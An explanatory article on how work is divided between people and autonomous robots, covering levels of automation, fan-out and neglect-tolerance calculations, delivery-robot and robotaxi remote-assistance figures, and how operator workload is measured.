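# Human effort and robot autonomy: how dividing the work affects reliability, workload and trust

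## What is being traded between people and robots?

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot can sense, decide and act without a person on a given task in a given setting. Human effort is the time, attention and physical work that people put into getting the robot's task done, including work they do remotely. People and robots can divide a job in many ways, from a robot that somebody steers with a joystick to one that nobody attends to. The division affects how often the job is done correctly, how hard people work and how much they trust the robot. Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide the work since at least the 1970s, at first mostly in undersea vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants, and later in robots in hospitals, homes and streets.

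Delivery robots, the wheeled boxes that carry takeaway food along pavements, are a convenient example because their job is easy to picture. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of an American company with more than 2,000 of these robots, describes an ordinary trip. The robot leaves its depot, drives to a restaurant, waits outside and notifies the staff, who load the food. It then drives to the customer, who meets it at the curb, unlocks the bin with an app and takes the food out. At night it returns to the depot to recharge. Most of the hard decisions come on the pavement and at road crossings.

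### One trip, five arrangements

In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. On a trip with one busy crossing in the middle, the person interprets the camera images, decides when to cross and works the controls, and the motors carry out the commands. Starship Technologies, another delivery-robot company, planned to start this way in Europe. Fortune (2016) reported that Starship's employees would drive the robots remotely until the robots became more familiar with their delivery areas, after which they would gradually become more autonomous.

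*Shared control* blends the person's commands and the robot's own into one movement. For example, the person pushes the stick towards the far kerb, the software detects a cyclist and cuts the speed, and the wheels turn at a compromise between the two. Both person and robot sense, decide and act at the same time. The emergency brake on Serve Robotics' machines is similar but cruder, because it overrides the person's command instead of blending with it. If a remote supervisor unintentionally puts a robot at risk of collision, the robot stops. In both cases, the person at the controls may not fully determine where the robot goes.

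Under *supervisory control*, the robot acts by itself while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. To cross a road, the robot senses the traffic, picks a gap and drives across. The person sees some of the same scene on video and either lets the robot cross or stops it. At Serve Robotics, remote supervisors monitor the fleet over mobile video and can help at crossings or where a robot cannot cope with the conditions.

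Watching is only part of a supervisor's job. In a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who did much to define the field, listed six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The first two come before the robot starts and the last comes after it finishes, so timing only the interventions undercounts the work.

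In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers a robot's questions or advises it, while the robot keeps control of its movement. The robot senses, acts and makes most of the decisions, and the person supplies a judgement on one point. Michigan Public (2017) described what happens when a Starship robot meets an unfamiliar driveway or a parked car with flashing lights. The robot calls for help, and a person, who may be as far away as Estonia, looks through its cameras and works out the best action. This is remote assistance if the person picks a route and the robot drives it, but teleoperation if the person takes the controls. Companies' descriptions of their own robots are hard to classify because the word "help" covers both.

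A supervisor can also notice trouble that the robot has missed, whereas an assistant who waits for calls hears only about trouble the robot's software has detected. This difference matters a good deal for safety.

Finally, the robot may cross with *nobody involved*. It senses, decides and acts, and if it finds no safe gap it stays where it is. According to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), the sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and the robots may wait a little longer than necessary to make sure. The company's help page, *What can we help you with?*, states that a robot in doubt does not cross. Serve Robotics reports that in certain environments its robots can drive "for periods of time" without a supervisor overseeing their movement, so "nobody involved" normally describes a stretch of pavement rather than a whole delivery.

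A real trip can involve several of these arrangements within half an hour. An *intervention* is any occasion when a person corrects, advises or takes over from the robot. In *mixed-initiative control*, either the robot or the person can change who is in control, the robot by calling for help and the person by stepping in unasked.

### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the best-known way of ordering such arrangements. It reviewed how people and computers might jointly run the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. Nobody could then build an undersea robot that did this work unaided, so the practical question was how much to hand to the computer. The report set out ten levels of automation, which the table below applies to the delivery robot's crossing.

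| Level | What happens at the crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes the whole decision and gives the computer a finished command to carry out. |
| 2 | The computer lists the options: cross now, wait, use another crossing. |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore. |
| 4 | The computer selects one action, and the person decides whether to do it. |
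| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know. |
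| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what the robot does when its supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor is distracted, a level 5 robot stays at the kerb, while a level 6 robot moves into the road. From level 7 to level 9, the division of labour hardly changes, but the amount the person finds out does. The ladder therefore ranks authority over a decision and information about it on a single scale, and researchers have criticised it for combining too much.

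It also leaves out most of what comes before a decision. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, addresses this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do much of the work at one stage and little at another.

A delivery robot might need a person's permission at every crossing. It detects the cars (acquiring information) and predicts where each will be in five seconds (analysis). A remote supervisor watches the video and chooses when to go, which is the stage that matters most to a pedestrian or a driver. The robot then steers itself across, around a pothole and up the ramp on the other side. Because it is highly autonomous at three stages and manual at one, no single number on the ten-level ladder describes it well.

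Once the work is divided into stages, researchers can rank systems by *degree of automation*, which depends on how many stages the machine does and how completely it does each. The ranking is ordinal, meaning it orders systems without measuring the distance between them. It works when one system does at least as much as the other at every stage and more at one of them. For example, if the robot just described also chose when to cross, and nothing else changed, its degree of automation would clearly be higher. But if one robot analyses traffic very well and leaves the choice to a person, while another analyses traffic poorly and makes half the choices itself, neither ranks higher, because there is no agreed way to weigh analysis against choice.

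Most of this work concerned automation in general, such as autopilots, alarms and control rooms. In 2012, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted it to robots in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They argued that robots differ from ordinary automation because they move about, handle objects and deal with people who may have had no training. Their scheme has ten levels, based on whether the person, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. The levels are manual work, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, batch processing, decision support, two forms of shared control, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy. Their "shared control" is broader than the blending of commands, since it includes cases where the person and robot both plan but only the robot moves.

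The order in which Beer and colleagues would have a designer work is perhaps more useful than the list. The designer starts from the task and the environment, works out what the robot *should* do, as opposed to what it can do, and to what extent, and only then assigns a level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore always depends on the task and the environment as well as the machine. Serve Robotics, for example, ties its robots' autonomy to an "operating design domain", the types of road, speeds and conditions for which the company designed the system. The same robot becomes less autonomous on an icy street outside that domain, even though its software hasn't changed.

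A percentage alone gives little information about a robot's autonomy. Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022) describes the robots as "over 99% autonomous" without specifying whether this refers to distance, time or decisions. Whichever it is, the figure would mislead if the remaining 1% consisted of the worst crossings.

### Where the human effort goes

The delivery trip takes at least five kinds of human effort, and more autonomy may reduce some without reducing others.

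*Attention* is watching video in case something happens. *Decision* is answering a question, such as whether flashing lights belong to an ambulance or a broken-down van. *Physical work* covers loading the food, taking it out and servicing the robot overnight. *Recovery after failure* begins when the robot cannot continue on its own. Serve Robotics, for example, sends a nearby team member when a robot is damaged or its battery is too low for the trip home. *Set-up* happens before the first delivery. Starship maps all of its delivery areas in advance, marking which routes its robots can and cannot use and where they are permitted to cross.

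Better software could remove most of the need for human attention without reducing the work of loading. It could also cut routine questions and leave only the hard ones, so that the supervisor makes fewer decisions but each takes longer. Effort can also move from one person to another. A human courier might have carried the bag to the door, but with the robot the customer walks to the curb, and that effort doesn't appear in the company's payroll. Beer and colleagues similarly warn that a robot may help with a task and still "impose new demands on the user".

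Serve Robotics acknowledges that every automated delivery robot still needs people to load, unload, maintain and remotely supervise it. The company nevertheless believes that robots deliver more "per unit of human effort". That may well be right, but it depends on whose effort is counted and which kinds.

### Reliability and trust

*Joint reliability*, the probability that a person and robot together do the task correctly, can be higher or lower than the robot's own success rate. In an invented example, a robot alone gets 95 of 100 crossings right. A supervisor rescues four of the five failures but twice misreads a blurred picture and spoils a crossing that would have gone well. Together they get 97 right. If the supervisor had rescued only one failure, they would have got 94 right, fewer than the robot alone.

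Serve Robotics argues that people are valuable for occasional support, especially in safety-critical decisions, because a robot that is safe without any human intervention takes much more time and money to build. It also argues that robots that rely primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. Both can be true of the same fleet, and finding out which effect is larger requires counting rescues and spoiled crossings.

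Rescue also requires *situation awareness*, which is a person's knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. Someone who has driven the robot for ten minutes has a good deal of it, but a person who opens the camera feed in response to an alert starts with almost none and must work out where the robot is and what is coming before giving any useful advice.

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when it could fail. *Reliance* is what the person does with the robot, such as leaving it alone or taking over. People often use the words interchangeably, but reliance can differ from trust. A supervisor with twenty video feeds may leave alone a robot they have doubts about because another one is stuck. Another supervisor may trust a robot completely but take over at a crossing because company rules require it. Reliance exceeds trust in the first case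 and falls short of it in the second, so a log of takeovers is poor evidence of how much supervisors trust their robots.

More trust is not always better. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. A supervisor might reasonably trust a robot on an empty pavement and distrust it at a junction with a broken traffic light.

### The trade-off as a hypothesis

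Starship says that each of its robots at first needed two or three people to monitor it, but by 2022 one person could oversee tens of robots, confirming their decisions and helping when needed. Researchers describe such changes with *neglect tolerance* (how long a robot stays acceptably effective after a person stops attending to it), *interaction effort* (the human time or attention needed each time to get it going again) and *fan-out* (the number of robots one person can run effectively at once). Each Starship robot now gets a small fraction of a person's attention, and for most of its route the outcome depends on the robot.

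In its simple form, the trade is less human effort for more dependence on the robot. This dependence grows in steps. Under teleoperation, the person makes all the judgements about traffic, so safety does not depend on the robot's judgement. Under supervisory control, a bad judgement by the robot does harm if the person fails to catch it in time. With remote assistance, safety depends on the robot's software detecting when it needs help, because a robot that classifies a dangerous gap in traffic as safe sends no alert. A fully autonomous robot has no person to correct its mistakes.

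This is a hypothesis, and either half could be wrong. Human effort might move to the customer, the mechanic or the map-maker instead of falling, or it might take fewer hours but become more demanding. Depending on the robot might do no harm, or even help, if the person was the less reliable of the two. A fair test would give the same people the same task under different arrangements, count every kind of effort, and record joint reliability on days when the robot works and on days when it fails.

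## How many robots can one person look after?

Someone steering a robot with a joystick can look after only that robot. If they can leave it alone for a few minutes at a time, they can spend those minutes on a second robot, and perhaps on several more. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to calculate how many in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They considered robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They wanted robots that could do a lot with little human attention, so they measured a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it.

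### From the neglect curve to fan-out

Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can go without a person's attention before its effectiveness drops below the lowest level the designer considers acceptable. It can be read from a graph that plots the robot's effectiveness at each moment against the time since a person last paid attention to it. The curve starts high and falls, and NT is the time at which it drops below the acceptable level. For a robot that has to get somewhere, effectiveness could be the speed at which it approaches its goal.

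To explain the curve's shape, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a very simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. It accepts a compass direction and a distance, drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. On a single leg, the curve stays at full speed and then drops straight to zero. But the robot drifts and its odometer is inaccurate, so it stops early on some legs and late on others, and the average over many legs declines gradually. Neglect tolerance is therefore also an average, so a robot with a neglect tolerance of nine minutes will sometimes need help after two.

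A robot's effectiveness at a given moment can also mislead. A robot may look effective because it is approaching its target at full speed, even though it is driving into a dead end and will have to back out. A person watching the map would already have stopped it.

The other ingredient is interaction effort, IE, which for now is simply a number of minutes. The person spends IE minutes on the robot, and the robot then runs for NT minutes until it needs them again. One full cycle lasts IE + NT, and the person is busy for IE of it. Three measures follow:

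- *Robot attention demand* is the share of the person's time that one robot takes: RAD = IE / (IE + NT).
- *Free time* is the share left over: FT = 1 − RAD.
- *Fan-out* is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time: FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE.

A teleoperated robot has a neglect tolerance near zero, so its attention demand and fan-out are both close to 1. The table lists four invented delivery robots that need less attention.

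| Robot | IE (minutes) | NT (minutes) | Attention demand | Free time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| Runs longer alone | 1 | 19 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| Quicker to help | 0.5 | 9 | 5.3% | 94.7% | 19 |
| Runs longer but harder to help | 3 | 18 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 7 |

The formula can also be written as FO = 1 + NT/IE, so FO depends only on the ratio of the two times. Halving the interaction effort raises FO as much as doubling the neglect tolerance. Reducing the effort may also be much easier, since a clearer screen could save half a minute per call, while another nine minutes of independent driving might take years of engineering.

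In the last row, the upgrade doubles the time the robot runs alone, yet the operator can look after three fewer robots. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might reason for itself for a long time, but writing the instructions would take the person so long that the gain would disappear.

Fan-out can rise even when the average interaction gets longer. If new software handles the easy calls and leaves the hard ones unchanged, the average call gets longer, but the operator spends less time on calls in total. Fan-out drops only when the upgrade adds more work than it removes. This could happen if the robot's behaviour became harder to predict, or if an operator who hadn't looked at the robot for 18 minutes needed two minutes to find out what it had been doing.

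### What takes up the minute

Very little of the interaction effort is physical. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan in commands.

*Choosing* which robot to help takes no effort if the software shows each robot in turn, but the robot that most needs help may be last in line. If the software shows all the robots at once and the person picks, the choice is better but takes longer with every robot added. The software can also rank the robots by need. A good ranking brings the effort back to near zero, but a bad one may be worse than taking turns. For example, a ranking based on lack of progress would keep putting a robot with a broken wheel at the top, when it might be best to abandon it. Similarly, a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement will show waving trees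 in a storm.

*Understanding the situation*, or regaining situation awareness, probably limits fan-out most, in their view, however capable the robots are. A front-mounted camera doesn't show what is beside or behind the robot, so an operator who has just switched from another robot has to look around. This may take longer when software selects the robot, because the operator doesn't know why it was selected. In a mixed fleet, the operator also has to recall what that model can do.

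*Planning* depends on how hard the task is and how well the person understands the robot. Software can help by suggesting a route, but a bad suggestion may distract the person. *Expressing* the plan means turning an intention ("go round the van on the left") into inputs the controls accept. With a joystick, the person has to translate the whole manoeuvre into speeds and angles. If they can draw a path instead, the interface does this for them.

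Choosing and understanding both get harder as the fleet grows, so the formula can't use one fixed value for interaction effort. The original robot needed one minute of interaction for every nine minutes it worked alone, so one operator could manage ten. If each robot in the fleet adds three seconds to every interaction, the operator can manage only seven. With eight robots, each interaction would take 1.4 minutes, which reduces the fan-out to 7.4.

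### Measuring attention indirectly

Timing how long someone uses the controls would miss most of this work. An observer can't tell whether a person looking at a screen is diagnosing a robot or thinking about something else. Olsen and Goodrich therefore infer the amount of work from things they can count.

One way to measure how much attention a robot demands is to give the operator a second task. For the imaginary field, they suggest having the operator count nesting bullfinches while guiding the robot. If a new interface lets the operator find more birds without the robot arriving any later, the robot is demanding less attention. In 2002, Jacob Crandall and Goodrich used a version of this method in which participants did mental arithmetic while driving a robot with two kinds of remote control, one more autonomous than the other. With the more autonomous kind, participants did many more sums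 and their performance was marginally better. The difference was statistically significant, but there were very few participants, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

The other method is to measure fan-out directly. An experimenter can add robots one at a time until the team's results stop improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. Or they can give the person more robots than anyone could use and count at regular intervals how many are working acceptably. The average count is the fan-out.

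The interaction effort follows from IE = NT / (FO − 1). For example, if the robots run alone for nine minutes (NT) and a person manages seven of them (FO), the interaction effort is 1.5 minutes. If the operator's hands were on the controls for only one minute of that time, the operator spent the other half-minute looking and thinking.

Neglect tolerance is difficult to measure. An experimenter can put a robot down at random places with random goals and time how long it keeps making progress, but this measures only the robot and the terrain. Olsen and Goodrich found that in practice people often step in before the robot has any trouble, because they see a dead end coming or don't trust the robot. The time between instructions is a more accurate measure of how people use the robot, but it depends partly on the person.

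### Slow robots, busy streets and queues

The easiest way to raise neglect tolerance is to slow the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck every 900 metres and needs a minute of help each time. At 100 metres a minute, it runs for nine minutes between calls, so one person can manage ten robots. At half that speed, it runs for 18 minutes, so one person can manage 19. Both fleets cover 900 metres a minute, because nine of the ten fast robots are moving at any moment, compared with 18 of the 19 slow ones. The operator appears almost twice as productive, but the company has had to buy nine more robots and delivers the same amount of food.

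Whether a robot's slowness matters depends on the job. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot inspecting rocks and trees along its way may do better work by going slowly. But for robots that carry things or people, distance or trips per hour of human attention is a better measure than robots per person, because a slow or parked robot can't inflate it.

The number of robots one person can manage also depends on the surroundings. In the field of trees and rocks, the density of the obstacles matters, but the size of the field does not. If the obstacles were twice as dense, neglect tolerance would fall by about half, and the operator with ten robots could manage five. Moving obstacles, sensor errors and rough ground have similar effects, so someone who can handle ten robots on a quiet afternoon may be badly overloaded when children leave school and the streets get busier.

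The formula's limit of ten robots also assumes that each one needs help exactly when the person finishes with the last. Real robots get stuck at irregular times, and some have to wait while the person helps another. Queueing theory can be used to estimate these delays. Suppose that robots run alone for nine minutes and then need one minute of help on average, with both times varying at random (following exponential distributions, as is usual in such models). With five robots, a robot that needs help waits about half a minute for it. With ten, it waits two minutes, twice as long as the help itself takes, and on average about 7.5 robots are running, instead of the nine that perfect timing would allow. The operator is still idle for a sixth of the time because no robot needs help. Giving the same person twenty robots raises the number running only from 7.5 to nine and leaves ten waiting for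 help.

If two people share calls from twenty robots, instead of each looking after ten, the average wait falls from two minutes to about 1.4, because whoever is free can take the next call. How much a wait matters depends on where the robot is. A two-minute stop on a wide pavement does no harm beyond letting a delivery robot's food get cold, but the same stop can be dangerous for a car in a traffic lane.

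Sometimes a task can't use as many robots as one person could look after. Two targets need only two robots, and if too many robots start from the same corner, they get in each other's way. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, and it makes the measured fan-out lower than the person's real capacity.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

Calculating fan-out for a commercial fleet requires knowing how often the vehicles need help and how long each occasion lasts. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles how often their remote staff help. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to tell him.

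Their reasons varied. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, was confident in its procedures. May Mobility argued in its letter that companies don't measure help in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. Tesla didn't address the question in its letter. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, treated both its figures and its ratio of operators to vehicles as trade secrets.

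Waymo also argued in its letter that the raw number of requests isn't material to how well its cars drive. A car may request advice even when it could confidently continue without it, and it keeps driving while it waits. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car has resolved the question before anyone answers. Some requests aren't about driving at all, such as checks on whether the car is empty or clean. In the neglect model, a robot calls for help because it has stopped being effective. Many of Waymo's requests are made for other reasons, so a plain count would make its cars look more dependent than they are. But Waymo could avoid this by publishing a separate count for each kind of request. May Mobility's complaint is likewise a good reason to agree on a common definition, but it does little to justify withholding the figures.

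According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week the vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock make 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. Dividing the totals by that gives about 340 miles and 34 rides per agent-hour. An average ride therefore used less than two minutes of paid remote assistance, including the time agents spent waiting for work.

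The ratio of 3,000 vehicles to 70 agents, 43 to one, overstates how many vehicles one person looks after, for two reasons. First, many of the vehicles are parked, charging or being cleaned at any moment. If the moving ones average 15 miles an hour (an assumption, since Waymo gives no speed), it takes about 23 cars to drive the 340 miles covered each hour per agent on duty. A moving car would then need, on average, at most about 4% of an agent's attention. Second, keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, so the fleet has about ten vehicles for every agent employed. A taxi company would also need several drivers per car to run all night, so the comparison with taxis still holds, but the difference matters to anyone counting jobs.

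This information isn't enough to work out how often the cars get help. Suppose the agents spend half their time on exchanges that last ten seconds each. Each agent would then answer 180 requests an hour, or one for every two miles driven. If they instead spend a tenth of their time on exchanges of 30 seconds, each would answer 12 an hour, or one for every 28 miles. Both scenarios fit the totals and Waymo's statement that exchanges typically last seconds. These counts exclude requests that the cars resolve before anyone answers, and the number of those is unknown.

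Waymo says in its letter that the rate of requests per mile has fallen materially as the software has improved. That is plausible, but without a starting figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate was originally one request every two miles or one every two hundred.

Motional's letter reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026. If the number of other calls had stayed the same, there would now be fewer than 11 calls for every 100 in 2022. That would be a large improvement, but the share could also have fallen because other calls increased, and Motional gave no counts.

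### Advice and remote driving

The interaction effort depends heavily on what the remote person is allowed to do. Waymo's agents answer a question or suggest a path, which the car can reject, and then return to a general pool to wait for a request from any vehicle. This removes the effort of choosing a robot, and pooling shortens the queue, but the agent usually knows nothing about the car beforehand. Waymo said in its letter that a specially trained team could also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but that nobody had ever used this function outside training.

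Tesla goes further and lets its operators take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, according to its letter. They can do so only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff.

During those minutes the car's neglect tolerance is close to zero and it occupies one person completely. A five-minute drive takes as much of an operator's time as thirty ten-second answers, so even rare remote driving could noticeably lower fan-out. But it may also save a colleague an hour's trip across Austin, so Tesla's arrangement could well take more remote effort and less human effort overall. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that remote driving makes it more important to know how often Tesla's staff intervene. That is right for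 estimating workload, because an unexplained "intervention" could be a tap on a screen or five minutes at the controls.

Companies can also adjust the number of robots instead of the number of people. In its letter, Zoox describes monitoring its remote staff's workload in real time. When they are too busy, Zoox can call in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Fan-out on such a service therefore varies, and an annual average would hide any periods when the company had to take cars off the road. Keeping spare capacity for surges in requests is also one reason an ordinary day's staffing ratio understates how many cars a person could handle.

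### Delivery robots

The most complete recent figures for delivery robots come from Seoul, where Woowa Brothers, which operates the delivery platform Baemin, has run a commercial service from a store in the Gangnam district since February 2025. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The robots cover more than 7,000 kilometres a month, 99.2% of it without human intervention. *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) attributes that percentage to the company. It is a share of the distance travelled and doesn't account for how difficult the routes were.

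These numbers allow a rough check of the formula. If each intervention takes as long as before and there are one-eighth as many, the cycle from one to the next is about eight times as long, and fan-out should rise about eightfold. Two or three robots per person would become 16 to 24, or slightly fewer because deliveries have also become quicker. The company reports more than 20.

The agreement may be partly coincidence. Lee reports that Woowa Brothers also stopped having its operators watch every robot continuously, and the system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Someone who has to watch constantly has no free time in Olsen and Goodrich's sense, however rarely the robots get stuck, so the early limit of two or three robots may have come from the number of video feeds a person can follow. Some of the gain would then come from ending constant monitoring, not from better driving.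 The company could have made that change at any time, but it was reasonable only if the robots had become good at detecting when they were in trouble.

Looking after "more than 20 robots" is also probably less work than it sounds. The service runs 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, the robots need 1,400 hours to cover 7,000 kilometres, so on average only three or four are moving at once. The others are presumably waiting for orders, loading or charging. More will be moving at dinner time, and the operator has to be able to cope with that. If a single operator is on duty throughout, an hour of remote attention covers about 17 kilometres of delivery in Seoul, compared with about 550 kilometres of driving at Waymo. Much of that difference is because cars are faster and busier, and it doesn't show in the ratios of robots to people, which are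 20 and 43.

The size of the fleet also limits what the company has been able to test. It has only a little over 20 robots in the area, so one person may be able to look after more. *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), an August 2026 interview with Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics laboratory, reports that he expects the business to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across South Korea. At 20 robots per operator, 2,000 robots would need 100 operators on duty, so the company has reason to find out whether one person can handle more.

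In December 2026, Serve Robotics introduced a navigation model that learns from camera and laser data instead of following hand-written rules. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that the early rollout cut supervisors' interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places.

The effect on fan-out depends on whether the one-third cut in interventions is per hour or per mile. If supervisors intervene a third less often per hour, the time between interventions grows by half, and someone who could manage ten robots could manage 15. If the cut is per mile, the robots' extra speed in crowded places cancels it there. A robot that needs two thirds as many interventions per mile but covers one and a half times as many miles per hour needs as many interventions per hour as before. The supervisor there would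 be just as busy and could look after no more robots, although each robot would get more done. This is the slow-robot trick in reverse, and a company should be happy with it even though its number of robots per person would not change.

### The people outside the control room

Fan-out counts only one kind of worker, a problem Olsen and Goodrich noticed themselves. Roboticists often build a robot that runs well alone, then spend far longer reprogramming it than it ever spends running. Olsen and Goodrich argued that reprogramming is also interaction, and that counting it makes the neglected time a small fraction of the total.

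Waymo's letter says that remote agents are a relatively small portion of the staff who support its commercial fleet. It also lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, facilities managers and professional drivers who validate the technology. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose trade the cars may replace, now clean and service Waymo's vehicles. Guillaud (2026) describes in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* how depot workers also update the vehicles' software and go out to recover them.

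The robotaxi industry can look almost unstaffed or overstaffed, depending on who counts as support. Guillaud recalls a *New York Times* investigation that put the number of support workers at Cruise, another robotaxi company, at 1.5 per car. Waymo has 3,000 vehicles and roughly 300 remote agents, or about one agent for every ten cars. Waymo may well be more efficient, but the two figures count different people in different years, so they can't be used to measure the difference.

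*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises two studies in which researchers at George Washington University tried to count the whole robotaxi workforce. In the more recent study, Leah Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and John Paul Helveston used occupational data, observation and interviews to trace what happens to a taxi driver's tasks when a taxi has no driver. Several roles share some of the tasks, others become part of a new or larger job, and the automated system creates new work. For example, a driver who notices a spilt drink wipes it up between fares, but in a robotaxi someone has to detect the spill, a person or system has to send the car to a depot, and another person has to clean it.

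In the earlier study, from 2024, Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and Helveston modelled the costs of taxi and robotaxi services using company and regulatory documents, observations and interviews with 27 experts. They found that, in their model, replacing taxis with robotaxis reduced frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, so each remaining worker supports as much service as about two to four did before.

That is far from 43 vehicles per agent. The model depends on its assumptions about staffing, and fleets have grown quickly since 2024, so the true figure may now be higher. But remote help is only part of the work, and making it more efficient brings diminishing returns. If ten people run a small fleet and two of them help the cars remotely, doubling fan-out saves only one job out of ten, because the other eight people still have to clean, charge, repair and recover the cars.

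Customers also do some of the work, because Woowa Brothers' robots stop at the ground floor. 전 reports that nearly 60% of customers collect their order within a minute of its arrival, faster than Kim had expected. But having to come down puts some people off, and the number of users has grown more slowly than the company wanted, even when delivery is free.

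## Does more autonomy reduce the human's workload?

The fan-out formula weights every minute of human attention equally, but an hour of answering robots' questions could be more or less tiring than an hour of steering one robot. *Workload* is, roughly, how much of a person's limited mental and physical capacity a task takes up. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that counted 68.

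### Measuring workload

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire first developed for pilots. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Each scale normally runs from 0 to 100, and a worse performance rating counts as higher workload. In the original version, people also gave the six scales different weights, but the weights made little difference, so researchers now often use a plain average, called the Raw TLX.

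Although the average workload score is easy to collect, it is hard to interpret. Babaei and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much people's answers reflect the busiest moment, a typical moment or the total. The steps on the scale are also uneven, so a drop from 60 to 30 doesn't mean that the workload halved. In two samples, people who only waited still gave average scores of 12 and 15. Doing badly can also make a task feel harder, so a robot that often fails might raise the score without creating much extra work. Matthews (2019) suggests that such ratings may describe people's perceptions of themselves, which are only loosely related to their brain activity.

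An average workload score also doesn't show when its components change in opposite directions. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing a team of robots with plain teleoperation. On a scale of 1 to 5, overall workload was almost identical (2.43 and 2.48), but people using the new interface reported more mental demand (3.1 against 2.5) and less frustration (1.6 against 2.5). In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), by contrast, imperfect automation reduced drivers' mental and physical demand, but drivers found automated speed control more frustrating than driving by hand.

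Another method is to add a second task, like the mental arithmetic that Crandall and Goodrich used. Driving researchers have a standard version, the Detection Response Task, in which a light, sound or vibration comes every three to five seconds and the driver responds as fast as possible. Slow responses normally mean that driving is taking up a lot of capacity. But Vasta and Biondi (2025) warn in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that bored drivers can respond slowly too, so slow responses could indicate either too much work or too little.

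Researchers can use physiological signs to measure workload without relying on what people say or on a second task. Under a heavier workload, pupils tend to widen, the heart beats faster and with less variation, and the skin conducts electricity better. Researchers can record these signs throughout a task, which could reveal a short peak that a questionnaire would obscure. But many of the signs also change with other mental and physical states, so a racing heart might come from fear of the robot.

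The results of these methods often don't rise and fall together, so the methods don't all measure the same thing. Most of the robot experiments below rely on the questionnaire, so a lower workload in their results means that people *rated* the work as less demanding.

### When the robot takes over the hard part

Some of the reductions in workload are large. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a two-armed robot, both by teleoperation and with the robot doing part of the job itself, some starting with one method and some with the other. The average workload score was 61.7 with teleoperation and 32.9 with partial autonomy, and all six scales improved. The paper calls this a 46.7% reduction, which takes the scale too literally, but it is hard to doubt that workload fell.

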